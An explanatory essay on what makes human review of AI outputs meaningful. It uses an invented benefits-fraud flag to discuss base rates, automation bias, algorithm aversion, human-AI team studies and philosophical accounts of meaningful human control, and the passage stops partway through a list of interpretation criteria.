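# Meaningful human participation in interpreting AI outputs, and whether rules can require it

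## What happens between an AI output and a human decision

Government agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems to score, sort and summarise the cases their staff handle. Often the system produces an output, such as a score, a flag, a ranking or a stretch of text, and a person decides what to do with it. Interpretation is the step between the output and the decision, in which the person works out what the output indicates about the case, how far to believe it and what it justifies doing. Lawmakers and regulators rely heavily on this step, and many require the person's part in it to be "meaningful".

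A hypothetical benefits office pays living support to several thousand households. It has bought software that compares each claim with old files in which investigators found fraud. The software puts a red label, "possible fraud, 82", on the claim of a man who has moved twice in a year and changed his bank account last month. The caseworker who opens the file can stop the payment, ask the man for papers, or do nothing and let the money go out.

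Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the company that developed the software is the provider and the office that uses it is the deployer. The caseworker is the reviewer, who reads the output and can act on it, change it or set it aside. The man is the affected person, who bears the consequences.

### From output to action

Several things happen in those few minutes, and each can go wrong separately. The software first produces a number. The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a real tool of this kind to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. According to the tool's public record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the output is the probability that a request is fraudulent, and the model learned to estimate this from the outcomes of earlier requests. Officials presumably decided most of those outcomes, so the new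 number partly reflects their past judgments. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) raises the same concern about an American tool that predicts child maltreatment partly from welfare records, which earlier discretionary decisions had shaped.

The screen then either shows the score to the worker or hides it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers see a single risk score that condenses hundreds of data elements, and guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores. The DWP, by contrast, gives its staff no risk rating with a referral, doesn't tell them that the model made the referral, and mixes in referrals from a control group.

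The reviewer then interprets what she sees, weighs it against the rest of the file and acts. A decision that departs from the software's recommendation is called an override. Two reviewers may well disagree at this stage. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* cites earlier studies in which caseworkers gave the same case very different risk ratings, depending on things like experience and stress. Finally, the man may respond, perhaps explaining that he moved and opened a new account because his marriage ended. This is called contestation, and he can challenge the interpretation of the flag as well as the decision.

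An AI flag can affect a claimant before anyone reads it. BBC News, in *Universal Credit*, reported that the DWP put payments on hold until staff had dealt with a referral. The delay seems to have been short for most people. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, puts the median at one day for requests that staff went on to approve, though a median hides the longest waits. But where a flag suspends payment by itself, the payment stays suspended if the caseworker does nothing.

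This is roughly the difference between the common terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. The European Union's ethics guidelines on AI treat these as different degrees of oversight, as the law firm Kramer Levin explains in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The invented office has a human in the loop. If its software stopped payments overnight and the caseworker could restore them in the morning, she would be on the loop, even though her screen and powers would be the same.

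Neither term describes what she understands, and the similar-sounding legal terms "human involvement" and "human oversight" don't either. Human involvement refers to whether a person, and not only the system, made a particular decision. Human oversight is a wider duty to put people in a position to understand, monitor, correct and stop a system.

### One flag, several readings

The caseworker could take the red label to mean "this person cheated", "this file resembles past fraud files", or "look here first", which suggests an order for her work without accusing anyone. On the first reading, she stops the payment. On the second, she probably asks about the moves and the bank account. On the third, she checks the file as she would any other.

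The second reading is closest to what the software computed, and the third may be closest to why the office bought it. The first goes well beyond the output, but the words "possible fraud" suggest it, and nothing on the screen rules it out.

Some AI outputs leave less room for interpretation than others. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compares two ways of directing staff who double-check applications for food benefits in the United States. A statistical risk score ranks the files but does not identify what is wrong with them, and a file near the top may contain no error. A flag from a language model would identify a specific discrepancy, such as one between a pay stub and the wages a caseworker typed in. In the paper's simulations, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined scores with flags. That ratio assumes,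 among other things, that checking a flag takes five minutes, that searching one part of a file takes ten, and that four in five flags are right. Nobody has yet shown that such a system performs this well on real files.

But the contrast between the two outputs does not depend on those assumptions. A reviewer can check the statement "These two figures differ," but it does not establish who is at fault, and in the American data some of the errors are the agency's own. The absence of a flag is ambiguous too, because a model that reads only the submitted documents cannot detect a job the applicant never mentioned.

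An accuracy figure can help a caseworker interpret a flag, but it does not settle whether to stop the payment. Suppose the office learns that 20 of every 100 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent, against 2 of every 100 claims overall. This supports reading a flag as "look here first", because a flagged claim is ten times as likely as the average claim to be fraudulent. It counts heavily against reading the flag as "this person cheated", which would be false four times in five.

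She needs to compare two harms to decide. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is fraudulent, $F$ the harm of paying a fraudulent claim and $H$ the harm of cutting off an honest household. If her only options were stopping and paying, stopping would do less expected harm when $pF > (1-p)H$. At $p = 0.2$ this holds only if $H$ is less than a quarter of $F$. At $p = 0.9$ it holds as long as $H$ is less than nine times $F$. A better model moves the threshold, but testing the software can't measure $F$ or $H$, so somebody has to judge how bad it is to leave a family without rent. Asking for papers is slower than paying but gentler than stopping, and may be better than both.

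The figure of 20 in 100 describes flagged claims as a group, and this man's file may hold a tenancy agreement and a court letter that explain everything the software reacted to. The figure also depends on what counts as "turned out to be fraudulent". The DWP counts a referral as correct when a human decision maker then refuses the payment. By that measure, it found the model 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the DWP also credited the model with identifying around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years that its staff rejected on review. These figures record how often reviewers refused what the model had picked out. They are good evidence about fraud only to the extent that the reviewers read their files correctly, and whether they did is in question.

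The ratio on its own also doesn't show how common fraud is among referred requests. A ratio of 2.9 is consistent with 29 fraudulent requests in every 1,000 referred, or with 580, and a reviewer should act very differently in those two cases.

### How much of the reading the software does

Software could contribute much more than the number and label described so far. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) distinguishes interpretation, the meaning a person finally arrives at, from interpretive work, the process of getting there. The paper is about Wikipedia editors trying to follow long, tangled discussions with the help of a language model. In the paper's model, the system extracts information, ranks it by importance, connects the pieces and presents the result. The more the system reshapes the raw material around what it ranks as important, the more interpretive work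 it does. This leaves less of that work for the reader, who has to rely more on the system's judgment.

In the benefits office, a modest version of the software might show the whole file with the two addresses and the new bank account highlighted. A more ambitious version might write a paragraph saying that the claimant's pattern of moves is consistent with organised fraud and recommending suspension. The caseworker is still formally responsible for interpreting the file in both cases. But the paragraph leaves out the court letter about the divorce, and she will notice only if she already suspects that something is missing. She may also be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. If she accepts the paragraph mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight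 of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws that conclusion.

Cho and colleagues propose leaving the final interpretation to people and linking every processed presentation back to the original data, with a rationale. The second safeguard seems stronger, since a person can have the final say and still have nothing to base it on.

[Correction to the sentence above: it should read "The second looks like the stronger of the two, since a person can hold the final say and have nothing left to base it on."]

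Their model comes from studies of Wikipedia, so extending it to caseworkers is an argument rather than a finding. It also needs qualifying, because software can do more of the interpretation without making the person's reading worse, provided the person can still check the evidence. For example, the discrepancy flag that Chohlas-Wood envisages requires more interpretation than a risk score, since the software has to read the documents and compare them, but it is easier for the reviewer to check.

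### What privacy, bias and compliance rules control

Privacy rules already govern which data an office like this one may collect, how it may use them and what it must tell people. The DWP, for instance, tells claimants in a published charter that it may use their data to detect fraud, and names AI as one of the methods. But a caseworker can still misread a flag built entirely from lawfully held data.

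Bias rules concern how outputs and decisions are distributed across groups. The DWP compares how often the model refers people in each group with how often staff then refuse them. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older claimants it referred at only 0.58 times the rate of the younger ones. The department treated this mismatch as a reason to retrain the model. The mismatch is also some evidence that staff were not simply refusing everyone referred to them. But if staff had been suspicious of the same groups the model referred most often, and had refused them most readily, the two ratios would have risen together, which the department reads as a sign of a good outcome.

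Compliance paperwork shows that somebody carried out a procedure. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's public register of algorithms and its entry for Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and leaves the final say to caseworkers. The entry had a "Yes" beside both the data protection assessment and the fundamental rights assessment. When the researchers obtained the rights assessment, they found no evidence of rights violations in it, but they also found that nobody tracked error metrics. They constructed a scenario in which a caseworker trusts Avola because it "implements the law", overlooks that its data are out of date and refuses an eligible person. The register entry would look the same whether or not this happened. The researchers did not observe such a case, and their study had eight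 participants.

Outside scrutiny can also stop short of how staff interpret an AI output. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the DWP model without further action. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that safeguards are in place. The published summary does not cover how staff read the referrals, though some of what the authority saw is classified.

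The invented office could pass every check even if the caseworker took every red label to mean "this person cheated". The privacy officer would find that the office holds the man's data lawfully, the statistician that its flags and refusals fall evenly across groups, and the auditor that each file contains an assessment, a log entry and a signature. None of them would have the job of asking the caseworker what she thought the label meant. Successful appeals might eventually expose the mistake, if enough people appealed.

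### Where the word "meaningful" comes from

One data protection rule does apply to the reviewer's role. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Regulators feared that organisations would avoid it by adding a human signature, so their guidelines, quoted in the Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, require oversight that is meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The UK Parliament has since put the phrase "no meaningful human involvement" into statute, as the British regulator, the ICO, explains in *Meaningful human involvement*. Guidance from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, goes a little further and says reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation. However, according to *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*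 (2025), nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

The other source is the argument over autonomous weapons. In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called, in *Killer Robots* (2013), for international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks. By 2014 the phrase had become central to United Nations talks on such weapons, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). Philosophers later built theories of control around it, but no definition has won general acceptance. Part of the trouble is that, as the phrase spread, it became unclear what humans were supposed to control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were using the phrase without specifying whether they meant control over weapon systems, their critical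 functions or, as Article 36 had intended, each attack.

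## Why people over-rely on AI outputs or dismiss them

To tell whether she trusts a flag too much or too little, a caseworker has to know how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent. Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 2%, or 200, are fraudulent, and the software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It then correctly flags 180 claims and mistakenly flags 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. Only 180 of the 670 flagged claims, or about 27%, are fraudulent.

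The software catches 90% of fraud, but that figure covers only the fraudulent claims and leaves out the 490 honest households that the software also flagged. It is easy to mistake the 90% for the chance that a flagged claimant cheated. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because it ignores how rare fraud was.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to build on. Before any flag, the odds of fraud are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as likely on a fraudulent claim as on an honest one (0.90 divided by 0.05), and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

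$$\frac{1}{49}\times 18=\frac{18}{49}$$

Odds of 18 to 49 are a probability of 18/67, again about 27%. A likelihood ratio of 18 is strong evidence, and the claim is still probably honest only because fraud is so rare. In an office where 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same flag, shown on an identical screen, would mean an 82% chance of fraud.

### Adding what the reviewer knows

The caseworker also sees in the file that the man changed his bank account last month. Suppose 90% of fraudulent claims and 30% of honest ones show a recent change of account, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. She multiplies again, gets odds of 54 to 49, and now thinks it slightly more likely than not that he cheated.

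This would be right if the software had flagged the claim for unrelated reasons. But suppose it flags only claims with a recent change of account. Then every flagged claim has one, honest or not, so she learns nothing new from finding it in this file, and the probability is still 27%. She has counted the change of account twice, once through the flag and once on her own.

Writing $f$ for the flag and $e$ for her own evidence, the correct calculation is:

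$$\frac{P(\text{fraud}\mid f,e)}{P(\text{honest}\mid f,e)}=\frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(f\mid\text{fraud})}{P(f\mid\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{fraud},f)}{P(e\mid\text{honest},f)}$$

The last fraction measures how common her evidence is among claims the software has already flagged. She mistakenly used the figure for all claims. In a real office the overlap would usually be partial, so the right answer would lie between 27% and 52%.

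The difference can change her decision. If she could only stop the payment or make it, and thought cutting off an honest household was as bad as paying a fraudulent claim, she would stop it if the odds of fraud were 54 to 49 and make it if they were 18 to 49.

The court letter about the man's divorce is new evidence, because the software didn't have it. If papers like that turn up ten times as often in flagged honest claims as in flagged fraudulent ones, the chance of fraud drops below 4%. She adds most when she has information the software lacked. Her feeling that the file "looks wrong" adds much less if she is reacting to the same moves and bank account the software used.

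Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, turned this reasoning into a model of how professionals actually combine the two kinds of evidence. (The work first circulated in 2023.) It uses logarithms, so that multiplying odds becomes adding:

$$\log\frac{p(\omega=1\mid s^A,s^H)}{p(\omega=0\mid s^A,s^H)}=b\,\log\frac{\pi(s^A\mid\omega=1,\tilde s)}{\pi(s^A\mid\omega=0,\tilde s)}+d\,\log\frac{\pi(\omega=1\mid s^H)}{\pi(\omega=0\mid s^H)}$$

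The left side is what a radiologist believes about whether a disease is present ($\omega=1$) after seeing the AI's prediction $s^A$ and her own evidence $s^H$. On the right, $b$ is the weight she gives the AI and $d$ is the weight she gives herself. The symbol $\tilde s$ is the part of her own evidence that she takes into account when judging how much the prediction adds. An ideal reasoner has $b=d=1$ and takes all of her own evidence into account.

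Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when $b$ is larger than $d$, and automation neglect when $b$ is smaller. They call the double counting "signal dependence neglect", which means treating the AI's prediction as independent information even though it comes from the same X-ray. In their model, automation neglect alone is fairly harmless, because a person who moves too little towards a useful prediction still moves in the right direction, and AI help improves her diagnoses. Double counting is worse, because with it AI help can make some diagnoses less accurate.

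Agarwal and colleagues then tested 227 professional radiologists on old chest X-ray cases. For each case, the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve them. AI help was useful when the AI was very confident and harmful when it was unsure. The model that best fitted the data included both automation neglect and double counting. Given these results, they would send most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help, unless training can correct the mistakes.

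They measured accuracy by agreement with five specialists, since definitive tests often don't exist, and the participants knew that the cases came from past patients. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found underweighting, so it is not unique to these radiologists.

These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but they could still become too sure of a diagnosis when its prediction repeated what they had already seen for themselves, so I would not call them simply over-reliant or under-reliant.

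### Following wrong advice, and missing what the tool missed

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check code for security flaws, describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the tool did not flag. Skitka and colleagues showed both in a 1999 laboratory flight simulation. People with a mostly reliable aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted them. They did worse at monitoring than people who had no aid.

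*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, the experiment shows how much misplaced trust can reduce accuracy but is weak evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

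A study of knee scans using a real AI system found that the AI did much less harm. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without. Their accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. Across 8,000 readings, the AI corrected 833 errors and led clinicians into 132 new ones. The improvement far outweighed the new errors, though these made up 45.5% of the mistakes that remained.

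The clinicians could see how confident the AI was in each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. But in part of the low-confidence range, the AI misled them more often than it corrected them. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied being misled. This was a laboratory task, with one joint to examine and no patient present.

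Errors of omission are harder to notice. In the benefits office, the software misses 20 fraudulent claims among the 9,330 it doesn't flag. If the caseworker checks 100 unflagged files at random, there is about an 81% chance that she finds no fraud. She will learn from experience that checking them is a waste of time, which is nearly true for any single file, but the 20 fraudulent claims still go through.

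People over-rely on AI outputs partly because their attention is divided. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military found that people skip independent checks most readily when they have a lot else on their minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI.

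### First answers and persuasive answers

People also tend to keep their estimates close to the first one they encounter, whether it is the AI's or their own. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Across 560 estimates made with AI advice, they crossed a 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

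The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7%. That probably understates how readily the experts gave way to the AI, because the rate is calculated over all 560 estimates, including those where the AI agreed with them. Time pressure did not make the errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics.

Language models raise a further worry because they state their mistakes as confidently as everything else. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluency makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. *Trusting the Tool* cites some related evidence, in which fluent help from a language model left people with a strong sense of understanding but the least learning.

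In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied citations, which are similar to fluency. Forty-six physicians gave a total of 736 answers to multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

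Physicians adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their own in 64.6% of cases where they were right and the model was wrong. Citations strongly affected both rates. Physicians adopted correct advice 34% of the time when they saw no supporting citation and 76.9% when they saw one. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no apparent support, but only 34.8% when it did.

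That last figure rests on 23 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so physicians who already leaned towards the model's answer may have read its sources generously. Still, the citations were much weaker evidence than the physicians' behaviour suggests. The published percentages imply that most raters saw support for 143 of the model's 168 correct answers and 11 of its 24 wrong ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, compared with 18 for the invented fraud flag.

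The three experiments that counted changes of mind came out quite differently:

| Task | Readings with AI | Wrong answers put right | Right answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 8,000 | 833 | 132 |
| Skin disease questions | 736 | 110 | 23 |
| Tumour cell estimates | 560 | 29 | 38 |

These numbers depend on both how often the AI was right and how people responded to it, so a gullible reader would score well in this table if the AI were very accurate.

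### Dismissing good advice

The opposite failure, dismissing good advice, was more common in the skin disease study. In 171 decisions the physician began wrong and the model was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not take the correct answer. In 48 decisions the physician began right and the model was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the correct answer. The physicians therefore missed more than three times as many correct answers by dismissing good advice as they lost by accepting bad advice. The same figures imply that the model alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it.

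This suggests that a safety measure aimed only at over-reliance could easily make people less accurate. It doesn't justify copying the model's answers in a clinic, where the physician can examine the patient and the model can't.

Seeing a tool fail can lead people to dismiss it. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it did better than a human forecaster. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) says research on algorithm aversion shows that people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. *Trusting the Tool* adds that when people stop using an automated aid, false alarms are often the reason.

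The benefits office would get many false alarms even if its software worked exactly as described. About 73% of the flags are wrong, so there is roughly a 39% chance that the first three a new caseworker checks will all be wrong. She may well decide that the software is useless, even though its flags are a good guide to where to look first. A flagged claim is about 13 times as likely as the average claim to be fraudulent.

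But she may also pay a flagged claim after taking the flag seriously. She might read it correctly, put the chance of fraud at 27%, and pay because she thinks leaving an honest family without rent is much worse than paying a fraudulent claim. An office that counted only her overrides couldn't distinguish this from contempt for the software.

### Whether people and AI do better together

People both over-rely on AI outputs and wrongly dismiss them, so pairing a person with an AI may not improve results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better than the human alone when the human was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

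The same researchers have now repeated their review for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and coding. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

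Both findings can be true of the same experiment. If an AI is much better than its user, she will do better with its help, but the pair will still do worse than the AI alone. The skin disease study fits this pattern, as physicians scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with the model, while the model scored 87.5% alone.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of physicians using language models. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In the 2025 and 2026 trials, physicians did better with AI than without it, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

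Results vary a lot around the averages, and only the automated review's own authors have checked it, on a small scale. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where the person and the AI divided the work, though this is a correlation across studies, and other differences between the experiments may explain it.

Some human-AI pairs do better than either member alone. In the knee study, clinicians working with the AI were right on 96.4% of readings, compared with about 91% for the AI alone and 87.2% for the clinicians alone. This may be largely because the clinicians saw each patient's medical history along with the scan. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites a 2022 study of breast cancer screening in which combining the strengths of radiologists and AI also improved on either alone.

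Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks or written cases, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied real work. They followed 389 radiologists reading 117,063 scans at an American health system that had introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's flags and 97% of its negative results. They rejected 30% of the flags in the first year, but only 12% by the second.

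The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit either explanation. Follow-up scans don't settle the question, since only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Some radiologists rejected half of all flags, while others rejected almost none.

The study tracked how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts, as a rough sign of attention. Those who did so least and those who did so most both agreed with 81% of the flags, while those in the middle agreed with 91%. The first two groups may have reached the same rate for different reasons, the first by ignoring the tool and the second by checking it carefully.

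The Allegheny County child welfare hotline provides clearer evidence from real work, because a technical fault there caused some screens to show wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they could use other information about each case.

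## What would make a person's part in interpretation meaningful

The hotline workers in Allegheny County had their own information about each family, and they could depart from the score. The main accounts of meaningful participation all require something like that, but they differ on what else is needed. The benefits office example can be used to compare them. Suppose the caseworker has opened the man's file, seen the red label and stopped his payment. What would make her part in that decision more than a formality?

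### Control as responsiveness to reasons

An influential answer comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to strong reasons for and against the action, and is her own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces fails the first test, because she stays indoors even when she sees good reason to go out and help. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. The paper extends both tests from individuals to whole systems of people and machines.

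They call their first condition tracking. The arrangement must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. Getting the right answer isn't enough. They give the example of an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolves in its pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To track the difference, it would have to still give the right answer if the background changed.

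For the caseworker, this means asking whether a different file would have changed her decision. Would she have let the payment go out if the file had held the court letter about the divorce? If the office's policy is to keep paying households with small children while it makes enquiries, would she have noticed the children? The software doesn't have to take children into account, as long as she does and can act on it. But if she would have stopped the payment whatever else was in the file, the decision depended on the label and not on the man's situation.

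Engineers traditionally use a different idea of control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts their idea, a causal link between a controller and a machine, with the looser requirement that the machine's behaviour vary with people's reasons. A caseworker who presses "stop" on every flagged file has a strong causal link to the result but no control in the second sense.

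The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think responsibility lies with the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in either group satisfies the condition. The benefits office could easily end up in the same position. The provider's engineers might know that the software does badly on people who have just separated, but assume that caseworkers will catch the mistakes. The caseworker might accept that the decision is hers, but believe that the software rarely makes that kind of mistake.

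The person who satisfies the tracing condition could be a designer or a senior official rather than the caseworker. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a system can respond reliably to bad reasons. An office that wanted to frighten people off benefits could be fully in control of software that did so.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons the system should track, requiring only that they be human, and acknowledge that people may disagree about this. This leaves a large gap for anyone interpreting a fraud flag, because the office's reasons for saving money conflict with the man's reasons for needing rent.

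### What the reviewer herself needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) looks at the individual reviewer instead. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argues that a person can do this if and only if she meets four conditions.

- She needs causal power, which means being able to make a relevant difference. If a supervisor reverses every decision to pay a flagged claim, the caseworker's "pay" button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. An option that is merely unattractive still counts as real.
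- She needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge of her situation. She should know roughly how often the flags are wrong, what the software looked at, and what a stopped payment does to a household. She doesn't need to know everything.
- She needs self-control, which means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
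- She needs fitting intentions. A caseworker who only wants to clear her queue doesn't have them, and neither does one who wants to punish a group of claimants.

Sterz and colleagues say the first three conditions are enough to make someone morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This separates two kinds of ineffective reviewer who look alike from outside. It is fair to blame a caseworker who has the power, knowledge and self-control but doesn't care. If she cares a great deal but has no time to open the attachments, the blame belongs elsewhere, even if she signed the decision.

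The conditions can conflict. Making the caseworker justify her decisions may lead her to read more carefully. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the software, she may accept flags she thinks are wrong. Designers have limited influence over what she wants, although *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating work could make fitting intentions more likely.

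Sterz and colleagues left the words "enough" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of power and knowledge. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't try to say how much is enough. Their list is therefore a good guide to what might be missing from the caseworker's job, but it can't by itself establish that nothing is missing.

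### Producing a decision and correcting one

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what would happen if the person did nothing. They compare someone in the loop to a gate, because she is part of what produces the decision, and someone on the loop to a switch, because her role is to correct a process that runs without her. They think these roles differ in kind, although a well-known scale of automation puts a computer that waits for approval just one level below a computer that gives a person a short time to object.

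Whether the caseworker in the benefits office is a gate or a switch depends on the process. She is a gate for suspensions, because no payment stops until she acts, and a switch for payments, because they go out unless she intervenes. If she is off sick, payments continue both to the family and to people claiming fraudulently.

Neither position makes her part meaningful. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is properly prepared and well placed to monitor a process and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. They see this role as corrective. A caseworker who must approve every suspension and does so without thinking is in the loop but isn't an overseer. Even a conscientious caseworker would have difficulty overseeing the suspensions, because she would partly be checking her own work.

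Baum and Laux accept that one person sometimes has to do both jobs, and suggest adding an independent overseer at another level. In the benefits office, that might be a colleague who reads a sample of suspensions every month. She could correct how the office reads flags in future, but her review would come too late for people who needed the suspended payment for this month's rent.

Baum and Laux also distinguish a judgment that a person forms alongside the system from one that she forms through it. The test is whether she could have reached the same judgment by independent means. A judge who weighs a risk score against her own reading of the case probably could. A doctor who has learned from years of automated alerts what a dangerous patient looks like may not be able to, even when she overrides the system. The same is true of a caseworker who learned what fraud looks like from red labels.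 She might read every file with care, agree with the software and still not be giving a second opinion. Baum and Laux say this independence is a matter of degree, and that how to measure it is still an empirical question.

### The output as a candidate reading

The accounts so far contain little about interpretation itself. Hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, began with scripture and classical texts. One of its ideas is that people understand the parts of a text in light of the whole, and revise their view of the whole as they read the parts. Another is that every reader brings a background of language, history and expectations, which the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer called a horizon.

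Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, applies these ideas to text from language models. He treats an output as a candidate reading, a proposal about what the material means. He reserves understanding for people, who belong to a history and a community and can answer for their conclusions. The characteristic error, which he calls interpretive misplacement, is to treat a candidate reading as settled meaning. This happens when nobody has stated the sources, scope and values behind the reading, when other defensible readings have dropped out, and when the reader can't find the passages that support it.

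A bare score of 82 offers little to interpret in this way, though the words "possible fraud" offer more. Razeghi's account fits best if the office buys the more ambitious software, whose paragraph reads the man's moves and new bank account as consistent with organised fraud. Razeghi proposes six criteria for judging the whole episode of reading:

- Part–whole integrity means that each claim is faithful to the evidence and that the whole keeps the connections and exceptions. The moves and the new account are both real, but the paragraph fails because it omits the court letter that explains them.
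- Ambiguity sensitivity means identifying what the evidence leaves open and giving at least two readings of it. "Moved twice" could mean two new tenancies, or one new tenancy after a fortnight on his brother's sofa.
- Plurality means offering readings that differ in their conclusion, evidence or assumptions. "Organised fraud" and "suspicious activity" are nearly the same reading in different words. "Organised fraud" and "a marriage ending" are two readings.
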